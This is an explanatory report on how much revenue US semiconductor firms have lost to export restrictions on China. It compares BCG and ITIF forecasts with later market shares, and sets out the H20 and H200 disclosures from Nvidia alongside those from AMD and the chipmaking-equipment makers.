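# Estimated revenue losses to US chip firms from restrictions on exports to China

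## What the US restricts and what counts as a loss

Since 2018 the United States has tightened its limits on sales of semiconductors and chipmaking machines to China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the aim is to slow China's progress in advanced chips and in the computing and artificial intelligence (AI) that run on them, partly because Chinese policy puts commercial technology to military use. China is one of the world's largest chip markets, so the rules reduce sales for US chip firms, meaning companies headquartered in the United States that design or make semiconductors. This report covers estimates of how much revenue those firms have lost.

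People often cite three figures together for US chip firms' losses from the export restrictions, though each measures something different. The first, 37% of revenue, is a forecast of what the firms would lose if all their sales to Chinese customers stopped. The second, $4.5 billion, is a cost that one company, the AI chip designer Nvidia, booked in its accounts after a rule change. The third, $130 billion, is a fall in the stock-market value of American suppliers. Nobody can rank these figures or add them up, partly because the rules have changed almost every year.

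### The rules since 2018

The early measures targeted particular Chinese organisations, and most other Chinese buyers could still order American chips. By April 2018 the United States had imposed a near-total ban on exports of American components to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, according to Zongyuan Zoe Liu's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, on its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to the foreign organisations on this list. In 2020 the department extended the Huawei rules to any company worldwide that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei.

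That changed on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, introduced the first broad controls on advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The controls covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, so the company designed two substitutes for China, the A800 and H800, and cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 BIS restricted those substitutes by also considering a chip's total processing performance and its performance per unit of area. Nvidia then introduced the H20, a weaker relative of the H100. BIS issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) in December 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service,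 that round covered more chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips, and BIS added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence even for the H20, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), a Chinese news report on Nvidia's results. Four months later BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308, on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. The legality of this arrangement was uncertain because the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports and the export-control statute bars BIS from charging licence fees.

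President Trump made a larger reversal on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. Chris McGuire, an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the H200 was more than six times as powerful as the best American AI chip then available in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026. It moved chips of the H200's class from a presumption of denial, under which the bureau normally refuses a licence, to case-by-case review. An exporter has to certify, among other things, that it will ship no more than half as much of a product to China as it ships for use in the United States, and that an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips first.

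The manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China first have to enter the United States to meet the testing condition. The government collects its 25% at that point, as an import tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The most recent rule, summarised in the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 570 chips at the upper limit of the H200 class. Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary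 saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule also formally scrapped most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. Separately, the Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended until 10 January 2027 a rule that would extend Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026).

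An estimate of losses therefore applies to a particular version of the rules. It is hard to estimate losses on the H20 from a forecast based on the Huawei listing, or losses on chipmaking tools from the cost that Nvidia booked over the H20.

### Five meanings of "loss"

Lost sales are the revenue a firm would have earned without the restriction. Any figure for them is an estimate, because sales that never took place do not appear in the accounts. A charge is a cost the firm records in its accounts when stock, or a commitment to buy parts, loses value. Lost profit is the lost revenue minus the costs the firm avoided by not making the goods, plus any levy it now has to pay.

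Guidance is a company's published forecast of its next quarter's revenue, and a guidance shortfall is the amount by which a restriction lowers that forecast. Lost market value is the fall in a company's share price multiplied by the number of shares. It reflects what investors expect the company to earn over many years.

The most common mistake is adding a charge to lost sales. Suppose a chip costs $40 to make and would have sold for $100 in China, but a new rule blocks the sale and no other buyer wants the chip.

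| | No restriction | Blocked after the chip is built | Blocked before the chip is built |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Cost | $40 | $40, booked as a charge | $0 |
| Profit | +$60 | −$40 | $0 |
| Change in profit | | −$100 | −$60 |

If the chip is already finished, the firm goes from a $60 profit to a $40 loss, which leaves it $100 worse off. That $100 includes the $40 write-off, so adding the write-off to lost sales counts it twice and gives $140, more than the chip would have sold for. If the firm never built the chip, lost sales are still $100, but the firm is only $60 worse off because it didn't spend the $40 to build it. Real cases often fall in between. For example, a firm that hasn't built the chip but can't cancel a $15 order for parts is $75 worse off.

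A charge also need not be final. If a licence arrives a year later and the firm sells the written-off chip for $100, it reports a $100 profit on the sale that year, because it recorded the $40 cost the year before. Its total profit over the two years is the $60 it originally expected.

The revenue-sharing terms of 2025 and 2026 add a cost that is not included in a count of lost sales. If the government takes $25 of a $100 sale and the seller bears the full charge, the sale still happens, but the seller's profit drops from $60 to $35.

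A loss in market value differs from a loss in annual sales because it reflects the profit investors expect a firm to lose in all future years. If a firm expects to sell one such chip a year to China indefinitely, investors using a 10% discount rate would value the $60 annual profit at $600 ($60 divided by 0.10). A permanent ban would reduce the firm's market value by $600 and its sales by $100 a year. Both figures describe the same ban, but the $600 also depends on how long investors expect it to last.

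Guidance is closer to revenue, but a company can lower its forecast for reasons other than US restrictions. AsiaOne reported that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Nvidia then stopped shipping them and left them out of its forecast for the next quarter. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason. The US licensing policy for the H200 was still in place, so the missing $2.4 billion shouldn't be counted as the effect of a US ban without more evidence.

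### Three ways to count sales to China

The share of its China revenue that a firm has lost depends on which sales count as Chinese. A sale can be classified by the buyer's nationality, the shipping destination or the billing address. If a Chinese internet company orders AI chips for a data centre in Malaysia and pays through a subsidiary in Singapore, the sale is Chinese by nationality, Malaysian by destination and Singaporean by billing address. If an American phone brand has its handsets assembled in China, the chips go to China but the customer is American.

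In *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*, a Boston Consulting Group study commissioned by the US industry's trade association, Varas and Varadarajan counted chip demand by the device maker's nationality. On that basis, Chinese device makers bought $109 billion of chips from suppliers worldwide in 2018, or 23% of world demand. Chips from all suppliers for devices assembled in China, including foreign brands, came to about $160 billion. US firms sold about $49 billion of chips to Chinese device makers, which was 22% of the US firms' revenue.

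The choice of definition can change that percentage a lot, even if chip sales stay the same. US suppliers had about 45% of the $109 billion. If they had the same share of the $160 billion, which is only an assumption, their "China revenue" would have been about $72 billion, or 32% of the total.

Varas and Varadarajan prefer nationality because the company that designs a device usually chooses its chips, wherever the factory is. Their argument is good if the concern is that Chinese customers will switch suppliers. Nationality also fits much of the licensing system. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to sell advanced computing chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, another law firm's note, explains that this holds even when the receiving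 company is in a third country. Destination matters more for a rule that stops goods at the Chinese border, because it also affects foreign brands' factories in China. Billing address is the weakest indicator of who uses a chip, though companies can report it easily.

The November 2026 rule can cause losses that none of the three methods would count. If a Malaysian company wants chips for a data centre in Malaysia, pays from Malaysia and rents most of the computing power to Chinese firms, its supplier now needs a licence. If BIS refuses, the supplier loses revenue because of a control aimed at China, but that revenue would not have been counted as China revenue.

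### Lost compared with what?

A loss is the difference between a firm's actual revenue and the revenue it would have had without the controls. Analysts have to estimate the second figure, called the counterfactual. Suppose a firm's sales in China fall from $20 million to $12 million after a new rule. A before-and-after comparison gives a loss of $8 million. If Chinese rivals would have pushed sales down to $17 million anyway, the rule cost the firm $5 million. If demand was about to rise sharply and sales would have reached $40 million, it cost $28 million.

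It is hard to tell how much of the early decline in revenue the restrictions caused. Varas and Varadarajan report that median revenue growth at the top 25 US chip companies was 10% in the year before the first US–China tariffs of July 2018 and about 1% in late 2018. In each of the three quarters after the Huawei restrictions of May 2019, median revenue at the top companies fell by between 4% and 9%. Many of the companies blamed the trade conflict. But growth had already slowed to 1% before Huawei was added to the Entity List, so the listing can't explain that slowdown, and whatever caused it may have continued to hold down sales afterwards.

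China's drive for self-sufficiency is one alternative explanation for lost sales. Beijing set a goal of building a world-leading chip industry in 2014, years before the Huawei listing, and its Made in China 2025 plan aimed to meet 70% of domestic chip demand from domestic suppliers by 2025. Varas and Varadarajan considered 25% to 40% more realistic, but still estimated that the plan would reduce US chip firms' revenue by 3% to 9% even without US restrictions. Estimates that leave this out attribute to the controls sales that would have been lost anyway. But some of those the Congressional Research Service cites argue that the controls themselves encourage China to build its own chips. To the extent they are right, part of the loss to Chinese competitors should be attributed to the controls.

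Chinese import curbs raise a similar problem, because whether the sales they block count as losses from US restrictions depends on the comparison an analyst chooses. After Washington cleared the H20 in 2025, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another chip Nvidia had designed for China. Washington later approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, and about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne. Those stalled sales are mostly Beijing's doing if the comparison is a world in which only the 2026 US licensing terms were looser. But some may count as a cost of US policy if the United States is assumed never to have imposed controls, because Beijing might then have had less reason to turn buyers away from American chips.

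The AI boom, by contrast, hides losses. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 103% on a year earlier. It's quite possible that revenue would have grown even faster with free access to China, so this growth doesn't show that the controls cost Nvidia nothing. How much faster depends on whether Nvidia could have had more chips made. If it could, Chinese orders would have been extra revenue. If its manufacturers were already at full capacity, selling a chip to a Chinese customer would have meant one fewer for someone else, and the lost sale would amount to little more than any difference in price. The January 2026 rule addresses that second possibility by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers.

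## Forecasts from market models

The 37% figure comes from a market model. To build such a model, analysts take a year's chip sales, estimate how much US firms sold to Chinese customers, remove some or all of that amount, and apply rules for what those customers buy instead. Varas and Varadarajan published this one for the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in March 2020, when the Huawei listing was still the main restriction. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) commissioned it.

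### How the BCG model works

Varas and Varadarajan split the $474 billion of chips sold worldwide in 2018 into 32 product lines, such as graphics processors and image sensors. For each line they estimated how much Chinese device makers bought, and how much of that came from US firms. No public source breaks down sales to China that finely, so they assumed that US suppliers of a product had about the same share in China as worldwide. They adjusted this for Chinese chip firms, which they assumed sold only at home, and for Japanese and South Korean firms, which do better at home than abroad. The resulting estimate, $49 billion of US sales to Chinese device makers, is the starting point for the forecasts.

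Varas and Varadarajan then estimated how many of those sales US firms would lose. They assumed that customers on the Entity List would replace every American chip. They expected other Chinese customers, who could still buy American chips, to switch as a precaution where they could do so at low risk.

| Alternatives to US suppliers | Share of US sales that customers replace |
| --- | --- |
| At least one non-US supplier with 10% or more of the world market | 50–100% |
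| Only smaller non-US suppliers, with 10% or more between them | 30–40% |
| Almost none: US firms hold over 90% of the world market | None |

A customer with only one established alternative keeps 30% to 50% of its orders with US firms as a second source. The middle row is inconsistent with the study's appendix, in which customers replace nothing unless a single non-US supplier has 10% of the market. This inconsistency matters little, because the products concerned made up only 12% of Chinese demand and the difference is less than $5 billion a year.

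Under a full ban, these rules would no longer apply. Every Chinese device maker would have to replace every American chip, including the processors for which US firms hold over 90% of the market and substitutes would be worse.

### What makes up the $83 billion

In the first scenario, the restrictions of early 2020 continue unchanged. US chip firms' revenue falls by 16%, from $226 billion to $190 billion, and their share of the world market falls from 48% to 40%, mostly within two to three years. The second scenario is decoupling, a complete end to US chip sales to Chinese customers. Revenue falls by 37%, to $143 billion, and market share falls to 30%.

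That drop in share is 18 percentage points, or about 37% of the original 48%. Revenue falls by the same proportion because the model holds the world market at its 2018 size.

| Change in annual US revenue ($ billion) | Restrictions continue | Full ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese device makers gain or lose sales | −1 | +4 |
| Customers replace US chips because of a ban | −8 | −62 |
| Customers replace US chips as a precaution | −19 | 0 |
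| Research feedback | −8 | −25 |
| Total | −36 | −83 |

In the first scenario, blocked sales account for $8 billion of the $36 billion in lost revenue. That figure is probably a little high, because Varas and Varadarajan assumed that listed companies could buy nothing from US firms, while the 2019 rule still allowed sales of some chips made abroad. Another $19 billion comes from Chinese companies that could still buy American chips but choose not to, so the 16% estimate is mostly a forecast of how those companies would behave.

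The $62 billion in the second scenario is more than the $49 billion that US firms sold to Chinese device makers. The extra $13 billion presumably comes from two other groups that Varas and Varadarajan included: foreign manufacturers that assemble their products in China, and customers in other countries that would also lose access to US suppliers. The $4 billion gain arises because Chinese brands would lose sales abroad and make up only about three-quarters of them at home. Foreign brands, which buy more American chips, would gain the remaining sales.

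The forecast losses of 8 and 18 points of market share both include sales that US firms would have lost anyway to China's drive for self-sufficiency. Varas and Varadarajan put that loss at 2 points if Chinese chip firms came to meet 25% of domestic demand and 5 points if they met 40%, the same levels their two scenarios reach. Subtracting it leaves 6 and 13 points as the effect of the restrictions.

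### The case for the research feedback

The remaining $25 billion comes from cuts to research. When US firms earn less in China, they spend less on research, so their products become less competitive and they lose sales in other countries too. Varas and Varadarajan estimated this effect for each product line, with larger losses where firms spend a larger share of revenue on research and where the initial loss in China is larger. The effect adds 30% to 40% to the loss from China itself.

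The forecast assumes that US chip firms would cut research spending at least in line with revenue, which under a full ban means about $12 billion a year, or 30%. The cut could reach 60% if firms also tried to protect shareholder returns.

The main precedent for these forecasts is telecoms equipment. In 2000 three North American companies, Lucent, Nortel and Motorola, led the world market with combined revenue of about $100 billion. Demand collapsed after the dot-com bubble, and by 2005 their revenue had fallen 45%. They kept spending 12% of revenue on research, so their research budgets fell from $12 billion to $6.7 billion just as phone networks were moving to new wireless standards. Chinese manufacturers with cheaper equipment had about 20% of the world market by 2008 and 38% a decade later. European competitors bought what remained of the three firms.

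This shows that the spiral can happen, but it only weakly supports a figure of $25 billion. The three companies lost nearly half their revenue in an industry-wide crash, while also facing a change in technology. US chip firms also started from a stronger position. They spent $39 billion on research in 2018, almost double the total for chip firms in the rest of the world. After a 30% cut, they would still have spent more than those rivals did in 2018, but not after a 60% cut.

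US chip firms could also accept lower profits and maintain their research spending, an option the model leaves out. After the direct losses from a full ban, their revenue would be $168 billion. Keeping research at about $40 billion would take 24% of that, compared with the 17% to 20% they have usually spent. Shareholders might not tolerate the lower profits for long.

People who quote the result often leave out the feedback. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Costs of U.S.-China Economic Decoupling*, a fact sheet linked to a 2021 report, gives $83 billion as the yearly loss if US chip sales to China "drop to zero", without mentioning that $25 billion of this comes from lost sales outside China. It then warns that smaller research budgets would start a downward spiral in sales, which a reader could easily take as a loss on top of the $83 billion.

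The same fact sheet puts purchases of US chips by China-based firms at $70.5 billion in 2019, or about 37% of US firms' sales. That share matches BCG's 37% loss only by coincidence.

### ITIF's simpler model

*Decoupling Risks*, published in November 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, uses a model without feedback effects. It multiplies Chinese demand for chips in 2024, $151.3 billion, by the 50.7% that US firms supplied. The result is $77 billion, or about 24% of the $318 billion that US chip firms earned worldwide.

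BCG's forecast of a 37% revenue loss is 13 percentage points higher than the other model's, and the feedback accounts for about 11 of those points. Without the feedback, BCG's direct loss from a full ban is $58 billion, or 26% of 2018 revenue, which is close to the other model's estimate.

Forecasts disagree widely about milder restrictions. ITIF gives losses of $38 billion, $19 billion and $8 billion if US firms lose 50%, 25% and 10% of their China sales, respectively. ITIF assumed those percentages rather than estimating them, and calculated the dollar losses from them. The 10% case represents restrictions through the Entity List and costs US firms 2.4% of their revenue, whereas BCG forecast a 16% loss from the Entity List restrictions of early 2020. The forecasts differ mainly because ITIF does not count customers who can still buy from US firms but switch suppliers as a precaution.

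The models also differ on who gains. ITIF estimates that after a full ban, South Korean firms would gain $21 billion of the lost sales, EU firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion, Japanese firms $12 billion and Chinese firms only $9 billion. ITIF divided the sales of each product among the remaining suppliers according to their existing world shares. This method assumes no preference for Chinese suppliers, which is hard to reconcile with Beijing's policy. Varas and Varadarajan estimated that Chinese firms would gain 7 of the 18 percentage points of world market share that US firms lose.

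ITIF's figure for South Korea is also doubtful. ITIF assumed that US firms supply the same 50.7% of every product China buys, including memory chips, in which South Korean firms are very strong. It therefore estimated that US firms would lose $20 billion in memory sales and that South Korean firms would gain $16 billion of that. The $77 billion total does not depend on this assumption.

ITIF expects US firms to have 38% of the world market five years after a full ban, compared with 48% without one. After ten years the gap narrows slightly, to about 40% against 48%. It narrows because ITIF projected US sales to China to keep growing at their 2020–2024 rate of under 2% a year, while the world market grows at more than 5%, so those sales become a smaller share of the market each year. ITIF expects research spending to fall by about $14 billion in the first year, but in its model this never reduces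 later sales. BCG expects the damage to build up, and says US firms would be "extremely unlikely" to regain their lead.

### How the forecasts compare with what happened

The full ban never happened, so the 37% remains untested. BCG's milder scenario can be compared with later market shares, at least roughly.

According to the SIA figures that ITIF used, US firms had 50.4% of the world market in 2024 and Chinese firms had 4.5%. LaRocca's *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (2026) puts the US share for 2025 at 53.4%, the highest since 1984. LaRocca directs market research at SIA, which commissioned the BCG forecast. The Chinese share for 2025 comes from an article by a Chinese research group, TOP创新区研究院's *中国芯片一年卖了2400亿美元，但份额只有6%？* (2026).

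| Share of world chip sales | 2018 | BCG forecast if restrictions continue | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US firms | 48% | 40% | 50.4% | 53.4% |
| Chinese firms | 3% | 7% | 4.5% | about 6% |

Chinese firms' market share has moved most of the way to BCG's forecast, but US firms' share has moved away from the forecast. BCG expected South Korean firms' share to rise from 24% to 26%, but it was about 21% in 2025.

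This comparison depends on how the Chinese share is defined. The 6% includes only chip sales by companies with headquarters in China. TOP创新区研究院 also reports that China's chip industry had revenue of $240 billion in 2025, but that total adds together the revenue of designers, factories and packaging companies. It would be 30% of a world market of about $796 billion, which is not comparable with the 6% or with the roughly similar share that BCG expected China to reach only in the long run after a full ban.

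The sources also measure the market differently. BCG relied mainly on data from the research firm Gartner, while the later US figures come from SIA. Yole Group's *Semiconductor Industry 2025* gives US firms 56% of the 2024 market, almost 6 percentage points more than SIA. For 2025, the research firm Omdia puts the whole market at $831 billion, according to Evertiq (2026), while SIA puts it at $795.6 billion. Some of the apparent rise in the Chinese share between 2024 and 2025 may also come from a change of source. But differences of this size are too small to account for the gap between 50% and 40%.

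The AI boom is a more serious problem for the test. AI chips brought in nearly a third of the industry's revenue in 2025, according to the Gartner data in Bits&Chips' *Gartner global semiconductor revenue surges 21 percent in 2025*, and Nvidia became the first chip company to pass $100 billion in revenue. Converge Digest's *U.S. Semi Industry Sets Sights on $701B Market with Historic Reinvestments* reported that SIA had forecast a $701 billion market for that year. The actual figure was almost $95 billion higher.

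By a rough calculation, the AI boom could be hiding nearly all of the fall in US market share that BCG predicted, or none of it. Suppose AI chips were about $260 billion of the 2025 market. If US firms made 80% of those sales, their share of all other chip sales was about 41%, very close to BCG's forecast. If they made 60%, it was about 50%.

The boom also made ITIF's baseline too low. ITIF projected that without decoupling, US firms would earn $396 billion after five years, but they earned $425 billion in 2025. If their China sales had stayed at $77 billion, a full ban in 2025 would have cost them 18% of revenue instead of 24%.

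Some evidence predates the boom. In September 2021, SIA's *New Report Highlights Strength of U.S. Semiconductor Industry and Continued Challenges* put the US share at 47%, only a point below BCG's starting figure. The report came out halfway through the period in which Varas and Varadarajan expected most of the damage, though a worldwide chip shortage was making it hard to change suppliers.

The milder scenario is mainly a forecast about Chinese customers, so the US share of Chinese demand tests it more directly. In that scenario, US firms lose about $27 billion of their $49 billion in sales to Chinese device makers, and their share of those companies' purchases falls from 45% to about 20%. In 2024, US firms supplied 50.7% of Chinese demand.

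The 2024 figure may count Chinese demand more broadly and include foreign brands that assemble in China, but that would not explain the forecast's error. On 2018 volumes, even if those brands had bought only American chips, the US share of all chips going to China would have been about 46%. AI sales also helped US firms in China, since Nvidia did not yet need a licence for the H20 in 2024. Even so, Chinese customers do not seem to have switched away from US chips by then on the scale that Varas and Varadarajan expected. Their forecast for Chinese suppliers was closer. They expected the share of domestic demand met by those suppliers to rise from 14% to 25%, and the 2024 figures imply about 19%.

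Market shares don't show how much more US firms would have sold without the controls, and they also change for unrelated reasons. *Global semiconductor industry, 2026*, a January 2026 forecast from DIGITIMES, predicts that a memory shortage will raise South Korea's share that year. If the US share drops in 2026, memory prices may be the cause.

### Why the milder forecast may have missed

The controls became stricter after 2020, which by BCG's reasoning should have made the losses larger. But the forecast depended on Varas and Varadarajan's assumption that Asian and European chip firms could keep using American design software and machinery while selling freely to China. A few months later, the extension of the Huawei rules made that assumption false for sales to Huawei. ITIF's model depends on the same assumption, although such rules had been in force for years by 2025.

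If the restrictions also covered foreign suppliers, the direct loss under a full ban would hardly change, because US firms lose their Chinese sales whether or not anyone else can replace them. Later losses to foreign rivals should shrink, because those rivals would not have the extra Chinese revenue to spend on research. In the milder scenario, a Chinese phone maker gains less from dropping an American supplier if Washington can also cut off the South Korean one. That weakens the case for the forecast's largest item, the $19 billion loss from customers switching suppliers as a precaution.

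Both models also assume that rivals have the capacity to take over the orders. Varas and Varadarajan expected some turbulence while new suppliers expanded, but their forecast does not allow for a market in which every factory is full. In 2021, a Chinese customer that wanted to leave its American supplier might not have found another that could take the order. A rival that accepted it would have had to turn away another customer, who might then have bought from a US firm. Neither model counts such sales.

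The industry's sponsorship is a reason to examine choices like these closely. SIA's members sell the chips, and SIA also supplied most of ITIF's inputs. ITIF itself wants Washington to keep the controls "to a minimum". BCG claims sole responsibility for its analysis, and not all of its choices favour the sponsor. Varas and Varadarajan used the narrower measure of Chinese demand and did not assume that China would meet Beijing's self-sufficiency target. The estimate of the direct loss from a full ban is also well supported, since it is close to US firms' China sales in either model. The estimates for precautionary switching and research feedback depend much more on judgement, and together they make up $27 billion of the $36 billion loss in the milder forecast.

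## Losses measured after the controls took effect

Company accounts record some costs of the controls directly. Nvidia's disclosures about the H20, the weakened AI chip it sold in China until April 2025, are the most complete, but they include estimates of what Nvidia would have sold without the rule.

### Nvidia's H20 losses

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) warned investors to expect charges of up to about $5.5 billion for H20 stock, commitments to buy parts and related reserves. In May it booked a charge of $4.5 billion. Chief financial officer Colette Kress said on the *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the charge was smaller than forecast because Nvidia had reused some materials. The government had allowed no grace period for selling the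 remaining stock.

| H20 figure | $ billion | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charge expected in April 2025 | up to 5.5 | Cost |
| Charge booked for the quarter to 27 April | 4.5 | Cost |
| Sales that quarter before the rule | 4.6 | Actual revenue |
| Sales blocked that quarter | 2.5 | Lost sales |
| Sales missing from the next quarter's guidance | about 8 | Forecast of lost sales |

If the rule had not blocked $2.5 billion in sales, Nvidia's revenue for the quarter would have been $46.6 billion instead of $44.1 billion, so the rule cost it about 5% of its revenue. For the next quarter, Nvidia (2025) forecast revenue of $45 billion and said this reflected a loss of about $8 billion in H20 sales. Without the rule, the forecast would have been about $53 billion, so the expected loss was about 15% of revenue.

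Nvidia's $8 billion estimate looks plausible. Without the rule, the H20 would have brought in $7.1 billion in the first quarter, so Nvidia was assuming growth of about 13% in the next quarter, close to the 12% by which its total revenue had just grown. But if Chinese customers were stocking up early in 2025 because they feared a ban, some of those purchases would have replaced later ones, and $8 billion would be too high.

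The $2.5 billion and $8 billion figures cover consecutive quarters and total $10.5 billion, about 5% of Nvidia's $215.9 billion revenue in the financial year to January 2026. The $4.5 billion charge is a cost, so it doesn't belong in that total. It also relates largely to the same chips, since Kress said the write-down covered stock and purchase commitments for orders received before 9 April.

In May Kress said that the H20 had no market outside China, but in the following quarter Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer elsewhere. The sale allowed Nvidia to release $180 million of its reserves, reversing about 4% of the charge. The release reduced Nvidia's costs, although Fortune (2025) described it as a boost to revenue. Any further release in the same quarter of 2026 was insignificant, according to Nvidia (2026).

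Multiplying the quarterly figure of $8 billion by four would not give the annual cost of the US rule, because the obstacles to sales changed during the year. Kress said on Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that some Chinese customers had received US licences by late August 2025, but that Nvidia had not yet shipped anything under them. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s. By then Chinese authorities had raised security concerns about the chip, so the US rule was no longer the only obstacle.

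### The H200: licensed, restricted, then withdrawn

Expectations for the much stronger H200 were high. In May 2025, Kress said that China's market for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, would grow to nearly $50 billion, a figure that covered all suppliers, not just Nvidia. At the end of December 2025, after President Trump announced that H200 sales could go ahead, Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of the chips for 2026. At the reported price of about $27,000 each, those orders would have been worth at least $54 billion.

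Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue. At that rate, annual sales would be $9.6 billion, less than a fifth of the value of the reported orders.

Nvidia's guidance does not help measure the shortfall, because it left out sales of AI chips for Chinese data centres even for a quarter in which the company made some. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast total revenue of $108 billion, assuming no such sales. Actual revenue was $7.8 billion higher, and the China sales made up almost a third of the difference. Nvidia again left China out of its next forecast, in November. The new information was the statement by Kress, the interim chief executive, that the company was no longer shipping the chips.

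The obstacles to Nvidia's China sales changed several times in 18 months:

| Period | Main obstacles | Nvidia's sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late April to July 2025 | US licence requirement | No H20 sales to China |
| August to October 2025 | Limited US licences; Chinese security concerns | About $50 million of H20s |
| August to October 2026 | Chinese import restrictions; 25% US tariff | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips |
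| From November 2026 | Nvidia's decision to stop; Chinese import restrictions | No shipments planned |

Chinese import restrictions explain much of the gap in 2026. Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000 H200s in recent months, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune. The roughly 600,000 chips stored in Hong Kong were still waiting for Beijing's approval.

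At $27,000 each, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion. If Nvidia still owns them, it is missing that revenue, at least for now. If Chinese buyers or distributors have already paid for them, Nvidia has its money and the buyers or distributors bear the cost of the delay.

The reason for the November halt is less clear. The US government had issued new export rules the day before, but they did not change the H200 licensing policy. Some signs suggest the company made its own choice. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for months for permission to sell the chips, had resigned as chief executive the previous week. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* (2026) reported heightened scrutiny of Nvidia's business there. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that Nvidia announced a board committee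 to oversee export controls and trade risk on the same day as the halt. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted Harvey Jones, the company's first chair, as saying the board recognised that national security was changing Nvidia's market. But Kress gave no reason, and Nvidia may have concluded that Beijing would not let in enough chips to make the sales worthwhile.

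### Dividing a loss between several causes

Selling an H200 to a Chinese company requires a US licence, Chinese import approval and a willing seller. If two of these are missing, there is no obvious way to divide the lost revenue between them.

When two obstacles block the same sales, it is safer to report one loss and name both causes. Suppose Chinese companies want to buy $10 billion of H200s, but Beijing blocks the imports and Nvidia refuses to ship. Removing either obstacle alone would leave sales at zero, so measuring each by the sales its removal would restore gives no loss for either. Estimating what each would block by itself gives $10 billion for each, or $20 billion of losses on $10 billion of sales.

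In May 2023 China's internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products made by the US memory-chip maker Micron, citing security risks. Micron said the next month that about a quarter of its revenue came from customers headquartered in mainland China and Hong Kong, and that about half of that revenue was at risk. Because the restriction was Chinese, any lost sales don't belong in a count of direct losses from US restrictions, but they could reasonably count as an indirect cost if Beijing was retaliating for the US controls of October 2022.

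In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because its business there had not recovered from Beijing's ban. Any sales it gives up as a result are due to both the ban and Micron's own choice to withdraw.

### AMD and the makers of chipmaking equipment

TrendForce reported that AMD's MI308 came under the same licence requirement as the H20 in April 2025. AMD told investors that month to expect charges of up to about $800 million, and it booked roughly that amount in the quarter to June. In May it estimated that the rule would reduce its 2025 revenue by about $1.5 billion.

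AMD recovered much more of its charge than Nvidia did. In the last quarter of 2025, it sold about $390 million of MI308s to China and released about $360 million of its reserves, or 45% of the original $800 million charge. The original charge therefore overstates AMD's final cost.

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make chipmaking equipment, so their losses are separate from those of US chip firms. All three estimated the cost of the new controls for investors in October 2022. Applied Materials gave another estimate in 2025, after the Commerce Department extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies.

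| Company | Date of estimate | Expected loss of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied Materials | 12 October 2022 | About $400 million in the quarter to October 2022 |
| Lam Research | 19 October 2022 | $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023 |
| KLA | 26 October 2022 | $600 million to $900 million in 2023 |
| Applied Materials | 2 October 2025 | About $600 million in the 2026 financial year |

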